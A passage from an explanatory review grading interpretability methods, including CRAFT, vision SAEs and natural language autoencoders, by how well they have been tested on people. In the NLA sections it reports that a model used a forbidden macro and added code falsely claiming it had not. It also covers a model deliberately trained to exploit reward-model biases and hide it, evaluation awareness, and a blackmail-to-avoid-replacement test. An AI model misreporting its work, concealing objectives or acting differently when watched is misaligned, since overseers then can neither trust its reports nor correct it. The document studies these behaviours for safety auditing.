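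The researchers matched each neuron with a CRAFT feature. They took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, used CRAFT to split the layer's activations on them into ten features, and kept the feature that was most often the strongest. For instance, if a neuron responded to cats and cars, the matching feature might respond only to cats. The features affected the network's output about as much as the neurons did (slightly more in VGG16), so any advantage did not come from picking features that hardly mattered.

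Participants did the two-photograph task, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. Each person did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with CRAFT features.

| Experiment | Network | People analyzed | Neurons | CRAFT features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| II, categories matched | ResNet50 | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
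| III, categories matched | VGG16 | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The second experiment was designed to address a flaw in the first and in all earlier studies that used this task. In some trials, people could find the answer from the type of object alone. In one trial, the weakly activating photographs made it obvious that the neuron did not respond to monkeys, so people could reject one of the two new photographs even though it was hard to tell what the neuron did respond to.

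Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. When a category had too few, they used a broader one, such as "dog" instead of "spaniel". Category matching slightly lowered the score for neurons, as expected if people had been relying on the shortcut. The score for CRAFT features did not fall, so the difference between the two nearly doubled. After looking through the trials, the researchers concluded that the matching had only partly worked, so some shortcuts remain even in the matched experiments.

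The choice of unit also changed which network looked easier to understand. ResNet50 and VGG16 scored about the same with neurons (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet50 scored higher with CRAFT features (85.1% to 81.5%). Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's features were spread over more neurons, which fits the idea that it has more patterns sharing neurons. If so, earlier studies that ranked networks by their neurons may have underrated some networks. In both networks, people understood CRAFT features better in deeper layers, but there was no reliable trend for neurons.

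This is good evidence that people find these features easier to recognize than neurons, but weaker evidence that they understand more of the network as a result. The matching procedure splits a neuron's behavior into up to ten pieces and shows people the most common one. To know what the neuron does, someone would still have to understand the other pieces, and the study did not test how many of the others people can understand.

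CRAFT also built a new dictionary around each neuron, from only 300 photographs. A dictionary for a whole layer would be more useful in practice, but Colin and colleagues leave that test for future work. They also did not test sparse autoencoders or vision transformers. Their study had no placebo group, so there is no baseline from people without a useful explanation to compare with the 85.1%.

The team left out the answers of 89 people, some of whom had failed the practice trials. Leaving them out probably raised all the scores slightly, but this matters less for the differences between the two groups, since the same rule applied to both.

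Three of the six authors, Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and Thomas Serre, also helped to develop CRAFT. The design still gives reasons to trust the result. The team started from neurons that an outside group had sampled for the ResNet50 experiments. They rejected a rule for picking features that would have favored CRAFT, and instead picked features by how often they were active. Their score for neurons in the first experiment was also close to the outside group's 83%. But another team should repeat the comparison before anyone treats the size of the difference as settled.

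There is much less evidence for vision SAEs, although they are now the more popular tool. The bird study from the first section, by Chiaburu and colleagues (September 2026), began with only 21 participants and covered two units. For the second unit, which responds to water, people's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the real activations, compared with 0.88 for Gemma's scores. People also disagreed with each other about twice as much on this unit as on the branch unit.

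Both units were probably easier than most. Gemma did much better on them than its average over 200 features of the same SAE, which was about 0.35 on a slightly finer scale. The study also didn't compare SAE features with ordinary neurons, because its purpose was to check an automated score. It puts vision SAEs at level 3, but it can't answer the question Colin and colleagues asked about CRAFT. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that papers on vision SAEs often include no user study, and name work by Pach and colleagues as one of the exceptions.

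### Methods that write descriptions

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect are two of the best-known methods for describing units of vision models in words. MILAN looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions E where the unit is active:

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the regions, and the second penalizes those that would fit almost anything, so "spotted fur" can score higher than "an object". CLIP-Dissect starts from a list of concepts that the user supplies. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to find the concept whose scores best match the unit's activations across many images.

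According to Chiaburu and colleagues, MILAN's developers validated its descriptions by comparing them with descriptions that people had written. People supplied the reference answers, but nobody had to use a MILAN description for anything, so the comparison is closer to an automated score (level 0) than to a test of usefulness. It also assumes that the human descriptions are good. In the bird study, a person looking at the branch unit wrote "background/tree", and a method that produced the same words would agree with that person perfectly, even if the description was poor.

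Newer description methods differ mostly in how they find and check candidate descriptions. FALCON collects words from captions that match strongly activating images and drops words that also fit weakly activating images. INVERT combines labeled concepts with "and", "or" and "not" until the combination separates the images that activate the unit from those that don't. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model propose concepts from image captions, then generates pictures of each concept to see which activate the unit most. MAIA is a language model agent that designs and runs experiments on a unit, such as removing an object from a picture. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, which suits polysemantic units better than a single phrase.

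Several of these methods check their descriptions against the unit, which can make a description more likely to be true but not necessarily easier for people to apply. A later crowdsourced study ranked description methods. Such a ranking can identify the descriptions that fit best, but even those might not help a reader predict what the unit will do.

### Grades for the newer methods

The levels below are minimums, since a study in an appendix or a later paper can raise a method's level. "Open" means that someone still needs to check whether the method has been tested on people, not that nobody has tested it.

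| Method | Level (at least) | Strongest test with people | Who ran it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 3 | Covering task: 174 people, 19 output units in each of three networks | Its developers | No images; 2017 method |
| VITAL | 3 | MACO protocol: 42 people, 13 units | Its developers | Other image methods |
| DiG-IN, unit pictures | 1 | None; the ratings were of counterfactuals | – | – |
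| Feature accentuation | 1 | None; examples and a check on the network | – | – |
| DEXTER | 2 | Ratings by 100 people | Its developers | An earlier diffusion method (images only) |
| CRAFT features | 3 | Two-photograph task: 392 people, 80 features in each of two networks | A team that includes CRAFT developers | Neurons |
| Vision SAE features | 3 | Patch scoring: 16 people analyzed, two units | Researchers testing an automated score | A language model |
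| MILAN | 0 | None; agreement with human-written descriptions | – | – |
| CLIP-Dissect, FALCON, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA, Linear Explanations | Open | – | – | – |

The evidence for the four methods at level 3 varies widely. The CRAFT result is based on about 80 times as many units as the SAE result. Only the MACO study had a group that was given no explanation, so it is the only one that measured usefulness as defined in the first section, though only for units that already had names.

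The tests also come from a small group of researchers. Colin, Fel and Serre co-wrote the papers on MACO and CRAFT and the comparison between neurons and CRAFT features. They have done more than most developers to test their methods on people, but any habit they share in choosing units or excluding participants would affect much of the evidence in the table. The only outside test of MACO had 42 participants, and its result for hidden units was much less favorable than the original.

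## Checking which newer methods for language models have been tested on people

Other language models often write the explanations of language models and can score them too, so a team can produce and score thousands of explanations without recruiting any readers. There is even less evidence that these explanations help people than there is for explanations of vision models. No method in the table below rises above level 1, although four of the seven grades are still open. Even so, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already uses one of the newest methods, the natural language autoencoder, when it tests models before release.

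### Labels for neurons and dictionary features

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had a language model describe single neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The describing model summarized what the passages that most activated a neuron had in common. An automated score then measured how well this description predicted the neuron's activations on other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats Bills and colleagues' own warning that a description can score well by capturing something merely correlated with what the neuron does. Someone who relied on such a description might discover the mistake only when the kind of text changed.

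Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied the same procedure to dictionary features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One author also rated 162 units by hand. Ratings normally count as level 2 evidence, but these count as level 1 because the rater belonged to the team. Delphi, software from the research group EleutherAI, writes and scores labels for SAE features in bulk.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) label a feature using both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output, such as the words it makes more likely. Most labels cover only the inputs. For example, a feature might be active on the names of countries and push the model toward naming capital cities. Someone who knew only when the feature is active could pass a test on new passages without knowing how it affects the model's answers.

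An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others as a model produced a particular answer. In an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

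This is good evidence that the explanation was true, and better evidence than most written labels have. It doesn't show whether anyone except the people who made the graph could have read the graph. Šekrst and Geld add that each graph took a lot of human work, and that its features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original model.

### Explaining a whole activation

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a layer's whole activation at one point in a text, not individual units.

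An activation oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. A researcher places an activation in its prompt and asks a question, such as what language the source text is in, and the oracle answers in words. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), oracles are trained on questions with known answers. These include questions about a hidden system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts), yes-or-no classifications, and questions about which words come just before or after the position of the activation.

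In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one made up a story about choosing a memorable brand name. The team suspects that oracles can use the question itself to guess an answer. They caution that their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may invent answers less often.

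An NLA describes whatever it can recover from the activation without being given a question, so it helps when a researcher doesn't yet know what to ask.

Explanations of a whole activation are harder to test on people than labels for single units. A unit's label applies to many inputs, so a reader can use it to predict the unit's activation on a new passage, and researchers can compare the prediction with the real activation. An explanation of a whole activation covers only one moment in one text, so the two-photograph task has no direct counterpart. Researchers would have to ask people about something else, such as what the model will write next.

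The baseline also changes, because a person investigating an activation usually has the text it came from. If the explanation is that the user is probably a nurse, a careful reader may have already noticed this in the text. The fair comparison is therefore with people who read only the text.

NLAs also have no fixed list of units to sample from. An NLA can produce a new explanation for every position in a text, and a different one each time it runs. If researchers read the explanations before choosing which positions to show participants, they are cherry-picking, even if every explanation is genuine.

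The levels and "open" have the same meaning as in the table for vision models.

| Method | What it explains | Level (at least) | Strongest test with people | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written neuron descriptions (Bills and colleagues) | One neuron | Open | – | – |
| SAE feature labels (Bricken and colleagues) | One dictionary feature | 1 | One author's ratings of 162 units | Its developers |
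| SAE feature labels (Delphi) | One dictionary feature | Open | – | – |
| Output-based descriptions (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | One unit | Open | – | – |
| Attribution graphs | The steps toward one answer | 1 | None; the authors' own reading, checked by changing features | Its developers |
| Activation oracles | A whole activation | Open | – | – |
| NLAs | A whole activation | 1 | None; the authors' own case studies | Its developers |

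### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation h, and h itself goes into the prompt in the place where the numbers for one word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short pieces of text. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the text and produces ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

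L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always outputting h̄.

Nothing in L requires the text to be true, or even readable, and researchers disagree about how much a good reconstruction proves.

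The two copies can't start training as they are, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense. So the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stopped at random points and describe what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to continue. One passage, about a political purge in Korea, stopped at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed finishing, that the story was moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the passage was written in the style of a formal chronicle. The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

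Reinforcement learning does the rest. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a reward:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that received the highest rewards. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it produced after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

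The explanations are readable mainly because of the warm start and the penalty. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE went up. The format of short paragraphs under topic headings comes from Claude's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking Claude to imagine another model's processing introduces unknown biases. An NLA explanation may therefore sound like an account of a model's thinking partly because the training examples were written that way.

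### A rhyme about a rabbit

One of the paper's main examples is a rhyming couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completed it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The team applied the NLA to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The explanation has five paragraphs, and these are some of the claims in it:

| Claim in the explanation | What the prompt contained |
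|---|---|
| The text is playful, childlike verse | A rhyming couplet, so roughly right |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | No such header |
| Someone asks for help fixing a poem | No such request |
| It includes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | Nothing like it |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | The last words are "grab it" |
| A punchline about a hungry rabbit is coming | No rabbit, but the model then wrote one |

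The rabbit punchline (the discovery) and the white jacket (an error) are both missing from the prompt, so checking the explanation against the prompt would count against both. The rabbit is more credible because it comes up in nearly every paragraph and because the team ran an experiment on it.

They edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

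Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the push might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, and they offer a second experiment in reply. They asked the model for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanations and pushed the activation accordingly. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

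This shows that the activation carries something that affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show whether that something is a belief about rewards or, say, a representation of the instructions. The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the setup does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

To study false claims more systematically, the team also ran the NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify and judge every checkable claim in the explanations. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighboring positions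 were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

All of this concerns claims that anyone can check against the input text. The reason to use an NLA is to learn what the model is planning or suspecting, and there is no similar record for checking those claims.

### What the developers measured

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether explanations contain information that the activation should hold, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Language models graded the answers on five such tasks, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The team notes that a language model with the full text would probably do well on every task, so the scores allow comparisons between NLAs but don't show that an NLA adds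 anything to reading the text.

They then checked whether the verbalizer was passing information to the reconstructor through word order or odd phrasing that means nothing to a person. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But removing contradictory claims or cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially. Writing quality declined as training went on. The version that preserves the most information is therefore not the easiest one for a person to read.

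The largest set of measurements is about evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested. Models sometimes state this suspicion in their reasoning, and the team wanted to detect it when they don't. They took explanations at 50 random positions in each of the model's responses and had a language model flag any that referred to a test. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one explanation was flagged. On this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

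The measure rose when the team pushed the model's activations toward awareness of being tested, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a model that merely detected artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. The results therefore show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

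In this part of the study, people served only as graders. Two authors read 186 explanations and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them. This is good evidence that the grader correctly identifies which explanations mention a test, but it doesn't show whether those explanations are true of the model or whether reading them helps anyone.

### Audits run by agents

The NLA paper's most practical test resembles an auditor's job, but the investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, not a person. In an auditing game Anthropic had run earlier, teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective, and other researchers graded their reports.

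The model under investigation was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Part of its training text described a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The agent won if it established in its report that the model had learned that these behaviors exploited documented biases.

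Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA explanations that referred to known reward model biases.

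The NLA clearly helped, although most audits still failed. It mainly helped agents connect a behavior they had already seen to its cause, and it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found. When agents could search the pretraining text, they usually found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the team trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research on the same model had located a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

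Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two authors had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the automated grades matched theirs. The team also added a rule giving credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favors the kind of evidence an NLA supplies, and a grader from outside the team would have been a useful check.

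The main text describes no test in which people outside the team read and used NLA explanations, and neither do the appendix sections on training, the rhyming experiment or the reward experiment. If such a test appears elsewhere in the appendix, as VITAL's prediction test did in its appendix, the grade should go up.

Six months later, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed further tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, again without human readers. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to work out a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document itself.

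This seems to measure usefulness with a language model in place of a person, but the benefit depends on who is reading. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the documents alone, so explanations could add less. A person might well recognize a Victorian novel without help but fail to guess an essay writer's first language, so explanations could help people a lot on one task and not at all on another.

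Bazzani and Mossing also made the explanations more accurate by using a language model to reward verifiably true claims and penalize verifiably false ones in a short final phase of training. When they extended this phase, the text became vague and full of hedges. But the improved NLA was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and they cite a study in which NLAs gave no advantage over transcripts for predicting the effect of prompt edits.

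### Where NLAs are already in use

The best evidence from practice comes from a fault that Anthropic's researchers traced with an NLA. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA explanations mentioned the other language repeatedly, long before the model switched to it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

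The faulty data was real, and anyone with access could confirm it. This case comes closer to showing that the tool is useful than any of the automated scores do. But the people who solved it had built the tool, and they chose which cases to publish. No second team tried to find the fault without an NLA.

NLA readings also support statements in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's testing. In one case from the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model had to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and added a line of code declaring that it had not. Nothing the model wrote explained why. The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that nobody had mentioned.

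Anthropic's announcement reports that, by this kind of reading, NLA explanations indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against taking such figures literally. A whole transcript counts if one position out of 50 is flagged, and this rule is arbitrary, so the percentages can be used to compare one test with another but not to estimate how often the model believed it was being tested.

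Newer system cards contain similar numbers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness that affected a choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. The quoted description doesn't name the tools, so the figure may not come from NLAs.

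Demand for such tools is growing because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to focus on monitoring models' internals. By December 2026, Anthropic based some of the monitors on its deployed models on tools that turn activations into text, although the team did not yet trust these tools enough to make them the main safeguard.

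An NLA generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For long transcripts, people or programs have to choose which positions to examine.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lets outsiders try NLAs for two open models. In the announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warned about false explanations and asked for reliable tests that aren't easy to game. They also fed single SAE features to a verbalizer and sometimes got sensible labels, though they call this experiment "super unscientific". The experiment suggests an easier first study with people, since a label for one feature can be used directly in an ordinary prediction task.

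### Easy to read, hard to judge

In its announcement, Anthropic writes that trained researchers have to interpret the results of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs carefully, and describes NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue at more length that NLAs spare readers from studying exemplars to work out what a feature stands for, or tracing a graph. They add that the text can express more than a fixed list of features, and that other programs can search or summarize it.

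This is right as a point about convenience, because an NLA removes a step. Someone who instead sees that feature 4,071 is active has to find out what the feature means before thinking about why it is active here.

The developers still interpret what they read, though. They look for themes and give less weight to details, trust a claim more when it recurs at several positions, and try to confirm important findings with another method. It took research to discover these rules, and a newcomer who opens the Neuronpedia page has not practiced applying them. A fairly inexpensive study could measure whether people can use the rules to separate the rabbit from the white jacket, by giving them explanations and asking which claims are true.

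Fluent text may also make readers too confident. This is a concern because people in the vision studies were most confident about DINOv2's features and worst at locating them. Šekrst and Geld describe news coverage that presented NLAs as revealing models' actual thoughts. They fear that a regulator will treat an explanation as testimony and the lack of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

One of the paper's results shows why the second mistake would be serious. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA measure detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 sampled positions mostly missed the short passage where the model wrote this, and even explanations from positions right next to it didn't mention a test.

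## Estimating how much is unknown

Of the 21 methods graded in the last two sections, ten still have an open grade, and only four have a known prediction test with people. They are not a random sample of the field, so they can't be used to estimate how common such tests are. Researchers have tried to estimate this by counting papers and by grading the studies in them. A third approach is to compare the number of units whose explanations have been tested on people with the number that methods are claimed to explain.

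### Counting papers

The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. They first searched for "XAI" (short for explainable AI), or for words like "explainable" and "interpretability" close to "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. They then kept only the papers that also had "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", which left 253.

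Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 included a study with people. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. A summary from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126 instead of 128, which also rounds to 0.7%.

In the 0.7% figure, the 18,001 papers that failed the second search count as having no human study, although nobody read them. Some of them almost certainly had one. The words that could follow "user" in the search did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned a "user study" would fail unless it also contained one of the listed combinations. "Participants" and "crowd workers" would not match either.

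The first search could also miss papers about units. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of unit explanations on people, but they describe their work as "psychophysical experiments" on the "mechanistic interpretability of vision models". An abstract in those words would match neither search.

Other searches have found more studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 220 papers with user studies up to July 2022, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analyzed 607. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. This fairly defends their broad conclusion that human tests are rare. But their search could not show, as they also claim, that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that don't mention humans provide evidence from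 human tests.

Reading a random sample of the unmatched papers would be much more informative than assuming that none of them contain human studies. If someone read 200 and found human studies in six, that would be 3%, or about 540 of the 18,001 unmatched papers, and would raise the overall share from 0.7% to 3.7%. Because six is a small number, the true number of missed studies could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 1,150.

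The search results would cover all of explainable AI, including work on loan decisions, medical diagnosis and recommendations, so even a good search would not give an estimate for explanations of units alone.

### Is there a count for explanations of units?

There seems to be no published count of human tests in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of networks. The closest count is in *Position* by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), a different paper from Pičulin's, despite the title. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 11% of the papers reported a user study. The figure was 19% to 20% at a computer vision conference and a language processing conference, based on far fewer papers.

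They also found that 31% of the 617 papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, including SAEs, and 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. But they did not report how many papers on each topic had a user study. Since roughly 120 papers were on mechanistic interpretability and fewer than 70 of the 617 had user studies, the share of mechanistic interpretability papers with a user study could be anything from zero to about half.

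Moshkovitz and colleagues could narrow this range without collecting new data, because they already have an answer to every question for every paper. But they would need to check the user studies by hand. In a test of 25 answers, Gemini agreed with the researchers on 22. If it were wrong that often about which papers include user studies, its errors could outnumber the actual user studies, although this question is probably easier than most of the others.

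Most of the work of finding papers on SAEs in language models is already done. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) collected 199 records up to October 2026, narrowed them to 138 studies and published a register of them. They classify each study by how it builds its dictionary, how it uses the features and which language task it addresses, but they have no category for tests with people. Two readers could add that category in a few weeks.

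Those readers would first have to decide what counts as a test. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 SAE features, mainly to see whether an automated score agreed with their ratings. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the steps of an automated test on 30 features of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and each made 450 predictions of activations. This prediction task belongs at level 3, but its purpose was to show that GPT-5-mini could replace human judges. A yes-or-no count would include both as human tests, although neither was designed to measure how much explanations help people.

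It is possible to count the user studies for one family of methods. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of saliency maps in 52 publications. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's output. In nearly half of the publications, the user study was the main contribution rather than an addition to a paper about a new technique.

### Grading the studies that exist

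Counting studies gives a careful experiment and a one-question survey equal weight. Suh and colleagues found both kinds among their 128 papers. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many reach only level 2 because they simply asked participants whether they found something explainable, or had them compare the new method's explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

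Pičulin and colleagues assessed quality more systematically. They report that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The participants and settings also had little in common with the people and situations the explanations were meant for.

The lack of placebos matters most for opinion surveys. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that people will prefer almost any explanation to none, so preferring an explanation to none is weak evidence of its quality.

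The number of sound studies also depends on how the faults overlap. Suppose that 60% of the 607 papers lacked a baseline, 60% lacked a placebo and 60% lacked reproducible materials. If the same papers had all three faults, 243 papers would have none. If the faults were spread across different papers, every paper could have at least one. A reviewer should therefore record each study's faults together and report how many studies pass every check, as well as how many pass each one.

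Earlier studies had the same weaknesses. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from the previous five years. Explanations generally improved people's own sense of understanding but had mixed effects on objective understanding, which researchers measure with a task such as predicting the model's output. Only about a quarter of the papers measured objective understanding, and about eight of the 97 used explanations based on concepts, the type most similar to dictionary features.

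The number of user studies rose quickly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* lists 6 papers for 2018, 46 for 2020 and 84 for 2021. But if most of the new studies collect opinions, this growth may add little to what we know about whether explanations work.

Tests of unit explanations may be better than the average study in explainable AI. The first studies of feature visualization and the developers' test of MACO both included people who saw no explanation, which many studies in the field did not. There are too few such tests to say more, and the field's average quality should not be used to judge any one of them.

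### Counting units

Coverage is the number of units tested on people divided by the number of units that a method is supposed to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units in each of nine vision networks, or 756 in all. Networks like these have thousands of units each. Taking 5,000 as a round figure, the coverage is:

756 / (9 × 5,000) = 1.7%

For dictionary features, the share studied is usually far lower. The bird study covered two of the 12,288 features in its SAE, or 0.016%. Colin and colleagues' study of six vision networks covered several thousand features, which is exceptional.

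Dictionaries for language models can be much larger. Lamsiyah and colleagues list Llama Scope, a 2024 project that extracted millions of features from a single model with eight billion parameters. The several thousand features tested on people belong to vision networks, so dividing them by Llama Scope's millions would not measure coverage for either kind of model. The 30 features in *C²R* and the 40 in *From Input to Output* make a fairer comparison. Together they would make up 0.007% of a dictionary of one million features.

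Low coverage is a poor measure of ignorance. A team that trains a dictionary twice as large can halve its coverage without knowing any less about the features already tested. Full coverage is also unrealistic. At 30 answers per feature, a dictionary of one million features would take 30 million usable answers, plus many that would have to be rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected 57,310 responses in a study of only 756 units.

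### What a random sample can settle

Fortunately, the average over a large dictionary can be estimated from a small part of it. Suppose researchers want to know how often people choose correctly in the two-photograph task, averaged over all N units. They test n units chosen at random, and the scores of individual units have a standard deviation of s. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is about:

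1.96 × (s / √n) × √(1 − n/N)

The size of the dictionary appears only in the last factor, which is close to 1 whenever n is a small part of N. With s at 15 percentage points, the margins are:

| Units tested | Margin if there are 5,000 units | Margin if there are 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±5.4 points | ±5.4 points |
| 84 | ±3.2 points | ±3.2 points |
| 300 | ±1.6 points | ±1.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.8 points | ±0.9 points |

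A sample of 84 units is almost as informative about five million units as about 5,000, although the fraction sampled is a thousand times smaller. The margins of error account only for the choice of units. A study with few participants also has error from the choice of participants, because different people might have done better or worse on the same units.

The formula works only if every unit has the same chance of selection. The bird study didn't choose its two units that way, so their average isn't a reliable estimate for the other 12,286. Researchers can favor some units, such as the most influential ones, and still estimate the overall average if they know each unit's chance of selection and none is zero. A unit that was twice as likely to be chosen then gets half the weight in the average.

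An average also doesn't show which units people misunderstand. Even if people understood all 84 units in a random sample, they could still misunderstand up to about 3.6% of the rest, which would be about 36,000 in a dictionary of one million features.

Rare features are harder still. If one feature in 10,000 is related to deception, researchers would have to draw about 30,000 features at random to have a 95% chance of including even one. Anyone who cares about such features should search for them and test them separately rather than rely on a good average.

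### What more sampling cannot settle

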